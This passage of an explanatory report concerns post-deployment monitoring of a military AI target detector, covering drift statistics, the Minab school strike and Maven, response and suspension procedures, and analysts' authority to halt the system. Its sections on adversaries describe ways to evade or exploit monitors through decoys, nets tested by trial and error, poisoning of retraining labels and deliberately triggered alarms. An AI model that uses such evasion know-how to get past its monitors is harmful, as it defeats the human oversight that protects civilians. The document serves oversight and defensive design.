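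Auditors make mistakes too, and nets that hide a launcher from the detector may also hide it from a person. If auditors recognise only 60% of the launchers the detector missed, the expected numbers fall to 0.6 and 2.5. A small audit using a second sensor, such as radar that penetrates netting, would be more informative than a larger one done by eye.

### Estimating performance from few confirmed facts

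Engineers have tried to avoid this work by estimating a model's performance from unlabelled data, meaning cases whose true answers are not known. One approach assumes that the model's confidence scores are accurate. If the model gives 100 alerts an average score of 80%, the method estimates that 80 are correct. Solozobov points out that the scores become unreliable when the meaning of the evidence changes, so the method typically overestimates performance when an accurate estimate matters most.

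Other methods look for disagreement between versions of a model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, generate many slight variations of a model's last layer and count how often their answers differ from the original's. The monitor raises an alarm if they differ much more often than they did on familiar data. The method is meant to react to harmful changes and ignore harmless ones, and it raised no alarm on hospital records from later years on which the model still worked well.

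How often the method detected harmful changes depended on the data. Given 50 cases at a time, it detected the change in 99% of trials on tissue images from different hospitals, 74% on everyday photographs and 69% on heart-disease records, where results also varied widely between runs. An older method, which trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones, detected the change in 98% of trials on the heart records but only 4% on the photographs. The researchers set the tests to allow a 10% false alarm rate, so 4% is no better than guessing. A unit cannot assume that a monitor with good published results will work on drone video.

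The estimates also depend on knowing why the data changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, or because a failed link between two databases has replaced some of their figures with zeros. The data looks similar either way. One estimation method assumes that the customers have changed. On an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, its estimate was off by only 0.01 when that was true, but by 0.16 when the database link had failed. In the second case, assuming that the model's performance had not changed would have given an error of only 0.09. When both problems occurred together, the two methods they tried did worse than assuming no change.

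If the drone's picture looks dustier, the cause could be dry weather or a new setting that compresses the video more. Engineers may need to retrain the model if the cause is the weather, or change the setting back if it is compression. Logging the camera, altitude and compression for every clip would let them tell the two causes apart. Leest and colleagues found that estimates generally improved when they modelled both sources of change.

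A few confirmed facts make monitoring much more dependable. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with a second model's guesses. In the simplest version, the second model estimates an error rate for a large set of unlabelled cases, and a small set of confirmed cases shows how far off its estimates are:

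estimated error = error by the second model's guesses + (true error − guessed error, both on confirmed cases)

Suppose a detector's error rate is 20% when estimated from the second model's guesses. On the confirmed cases, the same method gives 22%, but the true error rate is 30%. The correction adds this eight-point difference to the original 20%, giving an estimate of 28%. The formula does not require the second model to be accurate, although a more accurate one reduces the delay before an alarm.

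Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that combines confirmed and unconfirmed answers on a small question-answering language model, with one confirmed answer and 15 unconfirmed ones at each step. From step 200 they gave the model questions that it could not answer. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the combined monitor gave an alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only the confirmed answers gave an alarm at about step 530. In a similar test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor gave an alarm at about step 760 and the monitor that used only confirmed labels at about step 800, while a monitor without any confirmed labels gave no alarm during the test.

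The second model's guesses saved some time, but the delay remained long, partly because the method averages errors since the start of monitoring, so a good early record dilutes later failures. The alarm came 220 confirmed answers after the language model failed. A unit that confirms 30 cases a week would need more than seven weeks to collect that many. The experiments also used public test questions, most of which have one correct answer. Deciding whether a summary of an intelligence report leaves out something important is harder, and a second language model may overlook the same thing as the first.

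Better alarms do not necessarily lead to better models either. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that keep learning from a stream of data. In 12 of 29 combinations of model, alarm method and dataset, more correct alarms went with more errors, and in two they went with fewer. The result depended on how the researchers defined a correct alarm, and a correlation does not show that the alarms caused the errors. Still, the finding is a reason to judge a monitor by the errors it prevents rather than the number of changes it finds.

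### Getting at the truth during a war

Military units may never learn what a vehicle was, and confirmation often comes late if it comes at all, whereas banks eventually learn which loans went bad. Solozobov calls the time before the true answer is known the "blind period". If confirmation takes three weeks and the detector's sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the detector will miss 90 more launchers than expected before the first evidence comes in.

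Acting on an alert can also destroy the evidence of whether it was correct. After a strike, a burnt-out crane truck may be hard to tell from a burnt-out launcher, and if a launcher's crew spots the drone and drives away, there is nothing left to inspect. Hospitals have a similar problem, which *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines. If doctors treat a patient because software predicted a crisis, and the crisis does not happen, they can't tell whether the treatment worked or the prediction was wrong. Hospitals can monitor the software using only patients who received standard care, but this works best if doctors' decisions don't hide the cases in which the software has become much worse.

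The same bias arises in military use when a unit confirms only the vehicles that analysts nominated. In the decoy example, 16% of alerts are correct. But if analysts reject 70% of the ordinary false alerts and approve decoys as readily as launchers, about 29% of the vehicles they nominate will be real. A unit that follows up only nominations would believe it was safely above its 20% limit. To avoid this error, it needs to confirm a random sample of all alerts, including those that analysts rejected.

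Secrecy can prevent a unit from checking its detector against what another unit knows. A signals intelligence team, for example, may have located a launcher from its radio traffic but be unable to reveal that it can do so. The detector's unit could instead send the team its log of times, places and alerts. The team would compare the log with its own records and report only how many launchers it knew about and how many of those the detector flagged. It would have to choose its cases without looking at the alerts, and even then the cases would represent only launchers that use their radios.

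Weak communications links limit what a forward unit can send to the engineers who monitor its system. A week of video may be too much to send, but the counts behind a PSI calculation fit in a short message, and a few dozen random clips can follow when the link allows. Nguyen and colleagues designed their monitor to run on a small computer alongside the model, without access to the training data. That suits a ground station at risk of capture, because the enemy would not find the training data there. Engineers should also record when data is missing. If the enemy jams the link whenever it moves launchers, the monitor will receive data only from days without launcher movements and will show nothing wrong.

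Some changes affect too few cases for any of these statistics to detect. Suppose five of the 100 launchers are a new type that the detector never recognises. Its overall sensitivity falls from 90% to about 86%, and the unit gets four or five fewer alerts a week. An audit of 1,000 unflagged vehicles would find 1.5 launchers on average instead of one. No chart will distinguish these differences from chance, but an analyst who finds a single launcher of an unknown type has disproved the assumption that the enemy uses only the two known types. The unit should have a way to report such a discovery at once, without waiting for statistical significance.

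### An opponent who adapts on purpose

Most research on monitoring assumes that changes in the world are not a response to the monitor. Research on fraud is an exception, and is more relevant to war. Solozobov describes criminals who change their methods but keep the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so monitors that check only the inputs miss the change. An enemy that replaces launchers with an equal number of decoys has much the same effect, even if it doesn't know about the monitor.

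An enemy may not need access to the detector to find a weakness. The National Academies note that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can greatly alter a neural network's output. Getting the same effect by painting a real launcher is harder than editing a digital image, but the enemy can learn by trial and error. If it puts different nets on ten launchers and the drone never comes back to look at three of them, it can order more of those three nets.

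Natural changes tend to affect many vehicles, whereas an opponent can change only the few that matter. This weakens every monitor that relies on averages. Random audits are more reliable because the opponent can't plan to keep its launchers out of a sample that hasn't been drawn yet. Checks with a different kind of sensor are also more reliable, since a net that hides a launcher's shape may not hide its engine's heat. The team that played the opponent in the detector's tests could also keep working after fielding and try each new trick that troops report from the front.

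Solozobov distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what the system learns. A unit that retrains its detector on confirmed alerts is exposed to poisoning if its analysts confirm alerts wrongly. If they labelled convincing decoys as launchers, the next version would learn to identify decoys as launchers, and it would score very well when tested against those same labels.

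An enemy can also exploit the alarms. It could drive crane trucks through the sector for a week to push the share of correct alerts below the 20% limit and get the unit to stop using a detector that still finds 90% of the launchers. Keeping the limits secret makes this harder, but the analysts also need to find out what caused an alarm, because this tactic can produce the same figures as a detector failure.

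## Noticing changes in use and deciding when to restrict or withdraw the system

A unit can start using the launcher detector in a way nobody tested without any change in the detector's video, alerts or error rates. Statistical monitors track a model's inputs and outputs, so they don't detect that a crew has stopped opening the source video or that an intelligence file describes a building as it stood ten years ago.

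### Changes that data monitors miss

A tool's role often grows in steps that each look reasonable. In the invented unit, the detector flags vehicles and an analyst decides whether to nominate them as targets. On a busy night, a shift supervisor lets the highest-scoring alerts go straight onto the target list and plans to check them in the morning. The morning check becomes weekly. Two months later, the commander's briefing refers to "the detector's targets", although nobody decided that the detector should nominate targets.

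The Pentagon's Maven software has also taken on new jobs, though much more openly. US forces introduced it in Somalia in December 2017 as computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. By 2026 the Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. Each new job needs its own test, because evidence that software finds vehicles in drone video doesn't show that it ranks buildings well for attack.

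Reviews can get shorter for good or bad reasons. Experienced analysts recognise a combine harvester faster than new analysts do, so a fall in the typical review from 120 seconds to 100 may be harmless. If the typical review falls to 25 seconds, analysts have almost no time to watch the video.

Crew rotation is easier to measure. If a unit of 12 analysts replaces two of its original members each month, nobody who took part in the pre-fielding test is left after six months. The test results then show only how the detector performed with its former analysts.

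Manual search skill fades unnoticed in a unit that always runs the detector, because the unit never tests how well it can search without it. Patriot crews lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft in much the same way before 2003. In the detector's test, analysts working by eye listed 60 of 100 launchers, and the unit can compare results from later exercises with that figure.

New rules of engagement can change the consequences of an error without changing how often it happens. At the error rate measured in testing, about 59 wrong vehicles reach the target list each week. Most of these errors only waste time if the commander has to confirm each target with another sensor, but they can kill people if a new order drops that requirement.

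In Somalia, the US military introduced Maven at almost the same time as the rules changed. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's introduction and 153 in the two years after. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

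The figures do not show that Maven increased the harm either. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which ended the stricter standard of near certainty that had applied there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A unit that changes its rules and its software in the same month will have similar trouble telling which one changed its results.

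Each of these changes leaves a sign that someone can collect. The limits here are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Change | Observable sign | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector comes to nominate targets | Nominations without anyone opening the source video, or alerts going to people outside the scope statement | Test team, from the log |
| Reviews get shorter | The median review falls below 90 seconds | Test team, from the log |
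| Trained crews rotate out | Fewer than three-quarters of the analysts on a shift have taken part in an exercise in the past 90 days | Training officer |
| Manual skill fades | Analysts working by eye find fewer than 50 of 100 launchers in stored video | Training officer |
| Rules of engagement change | A new order on what the unit may strike or how sure it must be | Legal adviser |
| Stored intelligence goes out of date | The newest image behind a record is more than 90 days old | Intelligence officer |

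The shift supervisor is responsible for making sure analysts watch the video, but the test team should read the log, because the supervisor may have allowed the shortcut.

### A crew that rejects fewer planted errors

Suppose the unit runs a monthly exercise with 20 false alerts planted among realistic traffic. Its crews normally reject 14 of them, which matches the 70% from the pre-fielding test, but a later crew rejects eight.

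If that crew were as skilled as the others and its 20 decisions were independent, the chance of eight or fewer rejections would be

P(X ≤ 8) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 8, which is about 0.005

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k alerts out of 20. Chance would therefore produce a result this bad about once in 200 exercises. The calculation treats the 70% as known, which is fair because it comes from about 200 false alerts in the original test. Even if the true rate had been 63%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the chance of a result this bad would be only 3%. A unit with only one earlier exercise for comparison would have weaker evidence, since two equally skilled crews could differ by this much in the same direction up to about 4% of the time.

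If the crew also rejects only 40% of false alerts in real work, about 119 wrong vehicles reach the target list each week instead of 59, and the list's precision falls from 58% to 41%. This would not trigger the detector's written exit condition, because 31% of the alerts themselves would still be correct.

The unit should choose its alarm limit before the exercise. An alarm set at eight or fewer rejections would flag a crew whose rejection rate had dropped to 40% only about 60% of the time. An alarm set at ten or fewer would flag that crew 87% of the time, but would also wrongly flag a good crew in about one exercise in 20. That false-alarm rate seems acceptable when an alarm leads to a second exercise.

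Before retraining anyone, the test team should check that the planted errors were no harder to spot than usual. It should also check how many real launchers the crew approved in the exercise. Earlier crews approved about 18 of 20. If this crew approved all 20, the analysts may still be able to tell launchers from other vehicles but have become more willing to approve targets, perhaps because a commander keeps asking for more. If it approved only 14, they probably have trouble telling the vehicles apart and need more training.

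The approval rate in live work cannot replace this exercise because, unlike planted errors, it cannot distinguish a less careful crew from a better detector. As tested, analysts approve 140 of 288 alerts a week, or 49%. With the weaker crew, the rate rises to 69%. It would also rise to 69% if the crew stayed as careful as before and an update cut the detector's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5%.

Units should plant errors only in exercises, because a fake alert in a live operation can lead to a strike on a real vehicle, and a suppressed alert can leave a real launcher free to fire. Analysts who know that some live alerts are fake may also dismiss a strange but genuine one as another test. Showing archived practice clips during a live shift carries some of the same risk, so a unit that cannot prove that its software keeps them off the real target list should move them into exercises too. During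 operations, a second analyst can re-examine a random sample of past alerts without seeing the first analyst's answers. This puts nobody in danger, although a disagreement doesn't show which analyst was right.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, a US television station.

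The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November. Investigators had submitted them in April to US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, and an official told KEYT's source that the release was delayed because failures going back years needed more examination. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran was responsible, and the administration has not accepted blame. Almost everything known about how the targeting process worked internally therefore comes from unnamed officials.

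US responsibility has much broader support. A preliminary military inquiry found that US forces carried out the attack, two officials told The Intercept (2026). An Associated Press investigation concluded that at least one US missile struck the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council also attributed the strike to the United States. Its chair said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that the mission had no access to Iran and relied on 73 witnesses, satellite imagery and other material for its report as a whole.

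Outsiders have also established that the site had changed long before the strike. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that the wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) shows that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

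Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school, although the Pentagon has not published it. The Intercept's sources described a targeting error based on long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation reporting that US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who built the strike package never saw the remarks. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* suggests that nobody updated the file because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency.

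Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) alleges that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but it attributes the claim to CNN. By contrast, the analyst's remarks of 2019 apparently never reached anyone who could have acted on them. Connecting the databases would have helped with lost remarks, but it would not have stopped commanders from going ahead after seeing a warning.

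Accounts differ on how far reliance on AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error probably reflected a common human mistake in war and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. According to Torpey, officials later told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they expected this. Someone had entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

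These accounts are compatible if the error was already in the database and people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. This reading is plausible, but it relies on anonymous testimony, and the unpublished report may contradict it.

Torpey reports that Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Palantir also said there is no evidence that its software caused the error. If both Palantir and the officials are right, users were relying on a safeguard that the supplier had never agreed to provide. The same kind of assumption, which nobody was responsible for checking, left pilots without proper training before the Überlingen collision.

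Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. But The Decoder, citing earlier reports, said Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence establishes what Claude did with the Minab site.

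### What the case can show about checking that information is current

Minab shows that a person's approval adds little protection if the person is shown the same outdated record that the software uses. Semafor points out that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared old and current images. A ranking program that processed the record perfectly would have had the same problem, because the record itself was out of date.

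The case is also good evidence that someone could have discovered the change. The clues were in commercial satellite images, on Google Maps and on the school's own website. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that it was a military objective. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. The White House and the State Department reject the report, which is not legally binding.

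US and Israeli forces had little time on the first day, when they struck more than 1,000 targets, but planners can examine fixed sites before a war starts. If comparing old and new images took 30 minutes a site, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 analysts. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and some sites would need much longer, but a force preparing a campaign of this size could probably find 13 analysts.

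We cannot tell from this case how often Maven's recommendations rest on outdated information, because nobody has published a comparable check of the other targets. It is also unclear which safeguard would have saved the school. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no member of the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. The pace of the attack, the staff cuts, the unconnected databases and misplaced trust in software could each have mattered. The record had also been wrong for years before this war, so slower targeting would have corrected it only if someone had used the extra time to check it.

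Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies, which suggests that automated checks are feasible, but the number they miss is unknown. If the allegation about bypassed warnings is true, another warning might not have stopped the strike either.

A better check would require a current image beside the one that supported the original classification, and would keep the target off the list until a named person had compared them. The record should show when someone last verified what the building is used for, not when the record was last edited, because correcting a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old judgement look new. The maximum age allowed for a verification must also suit the kind of site. If the software marks 80% of targets as stale, people will soon learn to dismiss the warning.

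The launcher detector works from fresh video, but the unit using it also depends on stored information, such as the map of known launch sites. The map can go out of date, since a launch site may have become a bus depot. The intelligence officer should therefore date each entry and treat any entry overdue for a check as unknown until someone has checked the site again.

### A response procedure

The unit needs to decide in advance what to do when a sign crosses its limit. A procedure for the invented detector might look like this.

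| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Fallback while the step is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | One sign crosses its limit | Shift supervisor, within 24 hours | Another sensor must confirm a vehicle before any strike |
| Add human checks | The sign is real and the cause is the crew, or is still unknown after 24 hours | Shift supervisor | A second analyst judges each nomination independently, and unchecked alerts stay off the list |
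| Narrow the limits | Errors cluster in one condition, such as deep shadow | Unit commander, advised by the test team | Analysts search by eye in the excluded condition |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors began after an update, and stored clips confirm that the old version avoids them | Head of the test team | Analysts search by eye until the old version is running under its own written limits |
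| Suspend | An exit condition is met, a strike goes ahead after an analyst withdrew the nomination, or a milder step has failed | Any analyst can order an immediate halt; only the unit commander can end it before retesting, and must give written reasons | Analysts search by eye, starting with known launch sites, and tell the commander that coverage has dropped |
| Retest | The team has found and corrected the cause | Head of the test team | Analysts keep searching by eye while the detector runs in the background |
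| Readmit | The retest meets conditions written before it began | The official who first approved the detector | Alerts return, but another sensor confirms each target for the first two weeks |

The unit does not have to work through the table in order. If a strike goes ahead after an analyst has withdrawn the nomination, the unit should suspend the system at once. For a weapon that fires by itself, adding a second analyst may be impossible, so the unit should go straight to suspension if there is an unexplained fault.

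Stopping the system should require less authority than restarting it, because a needless halt loses some hours of coverage, while a mistaken restart can kill people. If the analyst who stopped the system was plainly wrong, the commander can restore coverage. But a commander who is short of targets is in a poor position to judge whether the retest was good enough.

The remedy has to match the cause. Restoring an earlier version of the software won't help if the crew has stopped watching the video, nor will more training correct a ten-year-old map. A unit can restore an earlier version only if it has kept that version and its test results. The earlier version may do worse against whatever the enemy has started doing since the update, so the test team should check it on recent clips as well as stored ones from before the update.

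A suspended detector can keep running in the background, with its alerts going to the test team, so that the team can check whether the fault persists. This also limits the damage if an enemy deliberately uses crane trucks to trigger the exit condition. If the test team finds that the trucks explain the false alerts and that the detector still performs as tested on other traffic, the unit can return the detector to use without waiting for a full investigation.

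For a crew that has been approving too much, the retest could be another exercise with 20 planted errors, of which the crew must catch at least 12 to pass. A crew that is back to catching 70% of errors would pass 89% of the time, and one still catching 40% would pass 6% of the time. Doubling both the number of planted errors and the pass mark would make it less likely that a recovered crew fails or an unrecovered one passes. The clips have to be new to the crew, or the exercise will mainly test its memory.

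### Withdrawing a useful system in combat

A commander may reasonably object that suspending the detector leaves people exposed to launchers it would have found. The earlier test results can be used to estimate this loss for the crew that now rejects only 40% of false alerts. The estimates assume that analysts searching by eye perform as they did in the test, and that two analysts' mistakes are independent.

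| Option for one week | Launchers on the list | Wrong vehicles on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the detector with the weaker crew | 81 | 119 |
| Require a second analyst to agree | 73 | 71 |
| Suspend the detector and search by eye | 60 | 20 |

Keeping the detector in use finds 21 more launchers than suspending it but adds 99 wrong vehicles, or nearly five for each extra launcher. With the original crew, it added about two for each extra launcher. Using a second analyst removes 48 wrong vehicles but also loses eight launchers, so this is a sensible first response if the unit has the staff.

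The commander has a good case for keeping the detector while the crew retrains if a second drone inspects every listed vehicle before a strike, but a very weak case without that inspection. A favourable weekly total does not excuse an attack on a vehicle that nobody properly checked.

Skill loss distorts this choice. Suppose the analysts are out of practice and find only 40 launchers by eye instead of 60, with the same number of wrong vehicles. Suspending the detector would then mean finding 41 fewer launchers a week, and keeping it would appear to add only about 2.4 wrong vehicles per extra launcher, down from nearly five. The detector would look more valuable only because the analysts had lost skill. Unless a commander keeps analysts in practice, the unit may have to go on using a faulty system.

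The balance also depends on the system's job. Turning off an automatic gun while missiles are approaching a ship could get the crew killed within seconds, so it may be better to keep the gun on but narrow its limits so that it fires only at objects that match a missile's speed and path. With a target list of fixed buildings, operators can usually wait another day for a current image before acting on it.

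Commanders will tend to see the harm from suspending the detector more clearly than the harm from using it. If a launcher fires on a town during a suspension, everyone will know the same day. If the detector stays in use and a farmer's truck is destroyed behind enemy lines, the unit may never find out. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that without such checks a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The unit should therefore record which launchers it missed during a suspension and what the vehicles it struck turned out to be.

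Commanders will sometimes still want to keep using a detector that has met an exit condition. An absolute ban would probably lead people to stop reporting signs that a condition has been met. A better rule would let the commander continue for 48 hours with a written reason, provided that another sensor confirms every target. The exception would then end automatically unless the official who approved the detector renewed it.

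## Giving people the authority, training and habits to question the system

Any analyst in the launcher detector's unit can order an immediate halt, but a junior analyst who knows that the commander is waiting for targets may not dare to. Airline crews have a similar problem. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors had played a part. In 31 of them, someone in the crew had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. Captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally, but the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, so the person who needed to object was usually the junior one.

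For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), the psychologists Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote asked 1,751 crew members of a European airline about times when they had thought safety required them to speak up. The crew members said they had kept quiet about half the time. Their reasons included fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and a belief that speaking up would change nothing.

These figures are only a rough guide to a targeting unit. The accident review left out flights on which a challenge prevented a crash, and the survey relied on memory. Pilots who stay silent can also die in the crash, while an analyst far from the strike faces no such risk, so silence could be more common in targeting. On the other hand, an analyst who rejects an alert contradicts only the software, and the unit's analysts do that well over a hundred times a week. Telling a commander that a vehicle already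 on the target list is a crane truck is much harder.

### Who may decide what

Van Deusen and Dzombak want teams to agree on a set of ethical principles, partly because this gives people explicit permission to question the wider effects of their work. General permission helps, but people can argue about what it covers, and an analyst has no time for that while a strike is pending. The unit therefore needs a written list of decision rights, showing who may make each decision without asking anyone else. All the details here are invented.

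| Decision | Who may take it | If that person is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a vehicle off the target list, or withdraw it | The analyst examining it | The vehicle stays off the list |
| Hold a pending strike for ten minutes to settle a doubt | Any analyst or the shift supervisor | Anyone else on the shift can order the hold |
| Strike although a doubt remains | The commander, with a recorded reason | No strike |
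| Halt the detector | Any analyst | Anyone else on the shift can halt it |
| Change the score needed for an alert | The head of the test team | The score stays the same |
| Install a new version | The head of the test team | The old version stays in use |

Ten minutes is long enough for a full check with a second camera. The last column follows a rule Smith takes from Nancy Leveson's work on software safety, that actions that lead to a safe state should be easy and actions that could lead to a dangerous one should be hard. Switching off may not be the safe state for a ship's gun under missile attack, so its crew would need a different list.

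A unit can tolerate quite a few mistaken halts of the detector, though commanders may worry that nervous analysts will keep halting it for no reason. In testing, analysts with the detector listed 21 more launchers a week than analysts searching by eye, but also 39 more wrong vehicles. If those differences are spread evenly over the week's 84 hours of daylight, a needless four-hour halt would cause the unit to miss about one launcher and list about two fewer wrong vehicles.

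### A reporting route outside the chain of command

Smith tells teams planning for unwanted consequences to ask who can report a problem and to whom. In most units, an operator would report it to the shift supervisor and then the commander. Both may have asked for the detector, and their superiors may judge them by the number of targets they find.

American aviation has a separate route for reporting safety problems. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator since 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received around two million reports, so people will use such a route, but the total doesn't measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

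A military version could go to a safety office at a higher headquarters that does not count targets. The office would need clearance to see the unit's video, and analysts would need to report on a classified system because they cannot describe a classified image on an unclassified form. A recent government survey suggests that this is a practical obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps said in its answer that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems.

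The safety office should also reply to every report by a fixed date, because people who hear nothing back conclude that reporting is pointless. Analysts with concerns about a strike due in the next few minutes need a duty officer they can phone. People in the area where the drone operates can't use any of these routes, so somebody has to collect their accounts, for example from local officials or groups that record civilian harm, and pass them to the same office.

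### Logs, incident reviews and protected time

After an incident, the official log may show which alert the analyst approved but not why. To reconstruct the decision, a reviewer also needs to know what was on the screen, what doubts anyone raised, whom they told and what answer they got. Much of this is spoken, so the unit should record the voice channel and keep a copy of the whole log where its own staff cannot edit it.

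A simple way to test the log is to pick one nomination at random each month and ask someone from another unit to reconstruct it from the log alone. If that person cannot work out within an hour who approved the vehicle and on what evidence, the log is incomplete.

For the review itself, Van Deusen and Dzombak give three categories of failure, from a public database that then listed 74 AI incidents:

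- **Specification.** The system's behaviour does not match what its designers really wanted. The detector flags anything with a long tube on top.
- **Robustness.** The system operates unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs. Haze hides the difference between a launcher and a lorry.
- **Assurance.** People cannot adequately monitor or control the system. A strike goes ahead after an analyst has withdrawn the nomination.

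The category helps determine who has to act. Developers must correct a bad specification, the unit can narrow its operating limits to exclude haze, and the commander and communications staff must repair the stop procedure. Near misses deserve the same review, because a misidentified crane truck reveals the same fault whether an analyst recognises it seconds before the strike or the strike kills the driver. The Pentagon does not yet have good habits for learning from experience with AI. GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Department of Defense, were not yet systematically collecting lessons even from their purchases of AI.

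All of this takes working time. Suppose the unit's 12 analysts each work 40 hours a week, or 480 hours together. The weekly audit of 1,000 unflagged vehicles takes 33 hours. A monthly exercise with 20 planted errors and 20 real launchers takes each analyst 80 minutes, or about four hours a week for the unit. A two-hour incident review with four people adds eight hours. The total is 45 hours a week, or about 9% of the analysts' time. Unless the roster sets those hours aside, analysts will spend them on live work in the first busy week.

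### Speculating about misuse

The Software Engineering Institute's methods for critical oversight start before anything has gone wrong. Smith writes on one slide, "Speculation keeps people safe". Smith (2022) demonstrates two exercises in another presentation, *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*.

The first is abusability testing, which Smith credits to Dan Brown. A team takes one feature and asks what its limits are, how someone could misuse it, and what would happen if they did. The second, from Casey Fiesler, is named after *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong, and has the team write an episode about its own product. Smith's example is an imaginary parcel tracker, meant for one person, that can report delivery errors. In a household of several people, it starts refusing everyone else's parcels and reports them to the carriers as mistakes.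 The plot ends with "And then…", and the team has to continue it.

A session on the launcher detector might examine a button that shares alerts with neighbouring units. Suppose the detector mistakes a crane truck for a launcher, and the alert goes to a nearby artillery unit that has no trained analysts and treats alerts as targets. The unit files a report of "a launcher at the crossroads", which enters the intelligence database. The next day, the detector flags the same truck again, and the analyst finds the artillery unit's report, which looks like independent confirmation. The team could prevent this by labelling every shared alert with its origin and barring anyone from using a report based on the detector to confirm the detector's alerts.

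Smith suggests prompts for teams that get stuck, such as a power cut, a lost signal, a hacked system or a back door. But the Institute's drone-swarm wargame showed that a team has trouble imagining what it has overlooked, so people who did not design the system should write some of the episodes.

### The Institute's checklist

The Institute also publishes a "Checklist and Agreement" for trustworthy AI. It accompanies a framework with four parts, which Smith describes:

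- *Accountable to humans.* People can monitor and control risk, and they make the final decisions that affect anyone's life, health or reputation. The team writes down which responsibilities belong to the system and which to people.
- *Cognizant of speculative risks and benefits.* The team identifies harmful uses and unintended consequences as well as good uses, and plans for them.
- *Respectful and secure.* The system is robust and reliable, respects privacy, and has security that its users can understand.
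- *Honest and usable.* The system identifies itself as AI, and its makers disclose its known biases and problems.

The checklist is meant to start conversations and help teams plan inspections. Smith adds uncomfortable questions, including who could be hurt, what the system must never do and how it shifts power. For the detector, the people at risk include crane drivers, farmers, anyone living near a launcher it misses, and the analyst who takes the blame. The question about power is less obvious but useful, because whoever sets the score needed for an alert determines which vehicles the analysts see, and so has more influence over the target list than any analyst.

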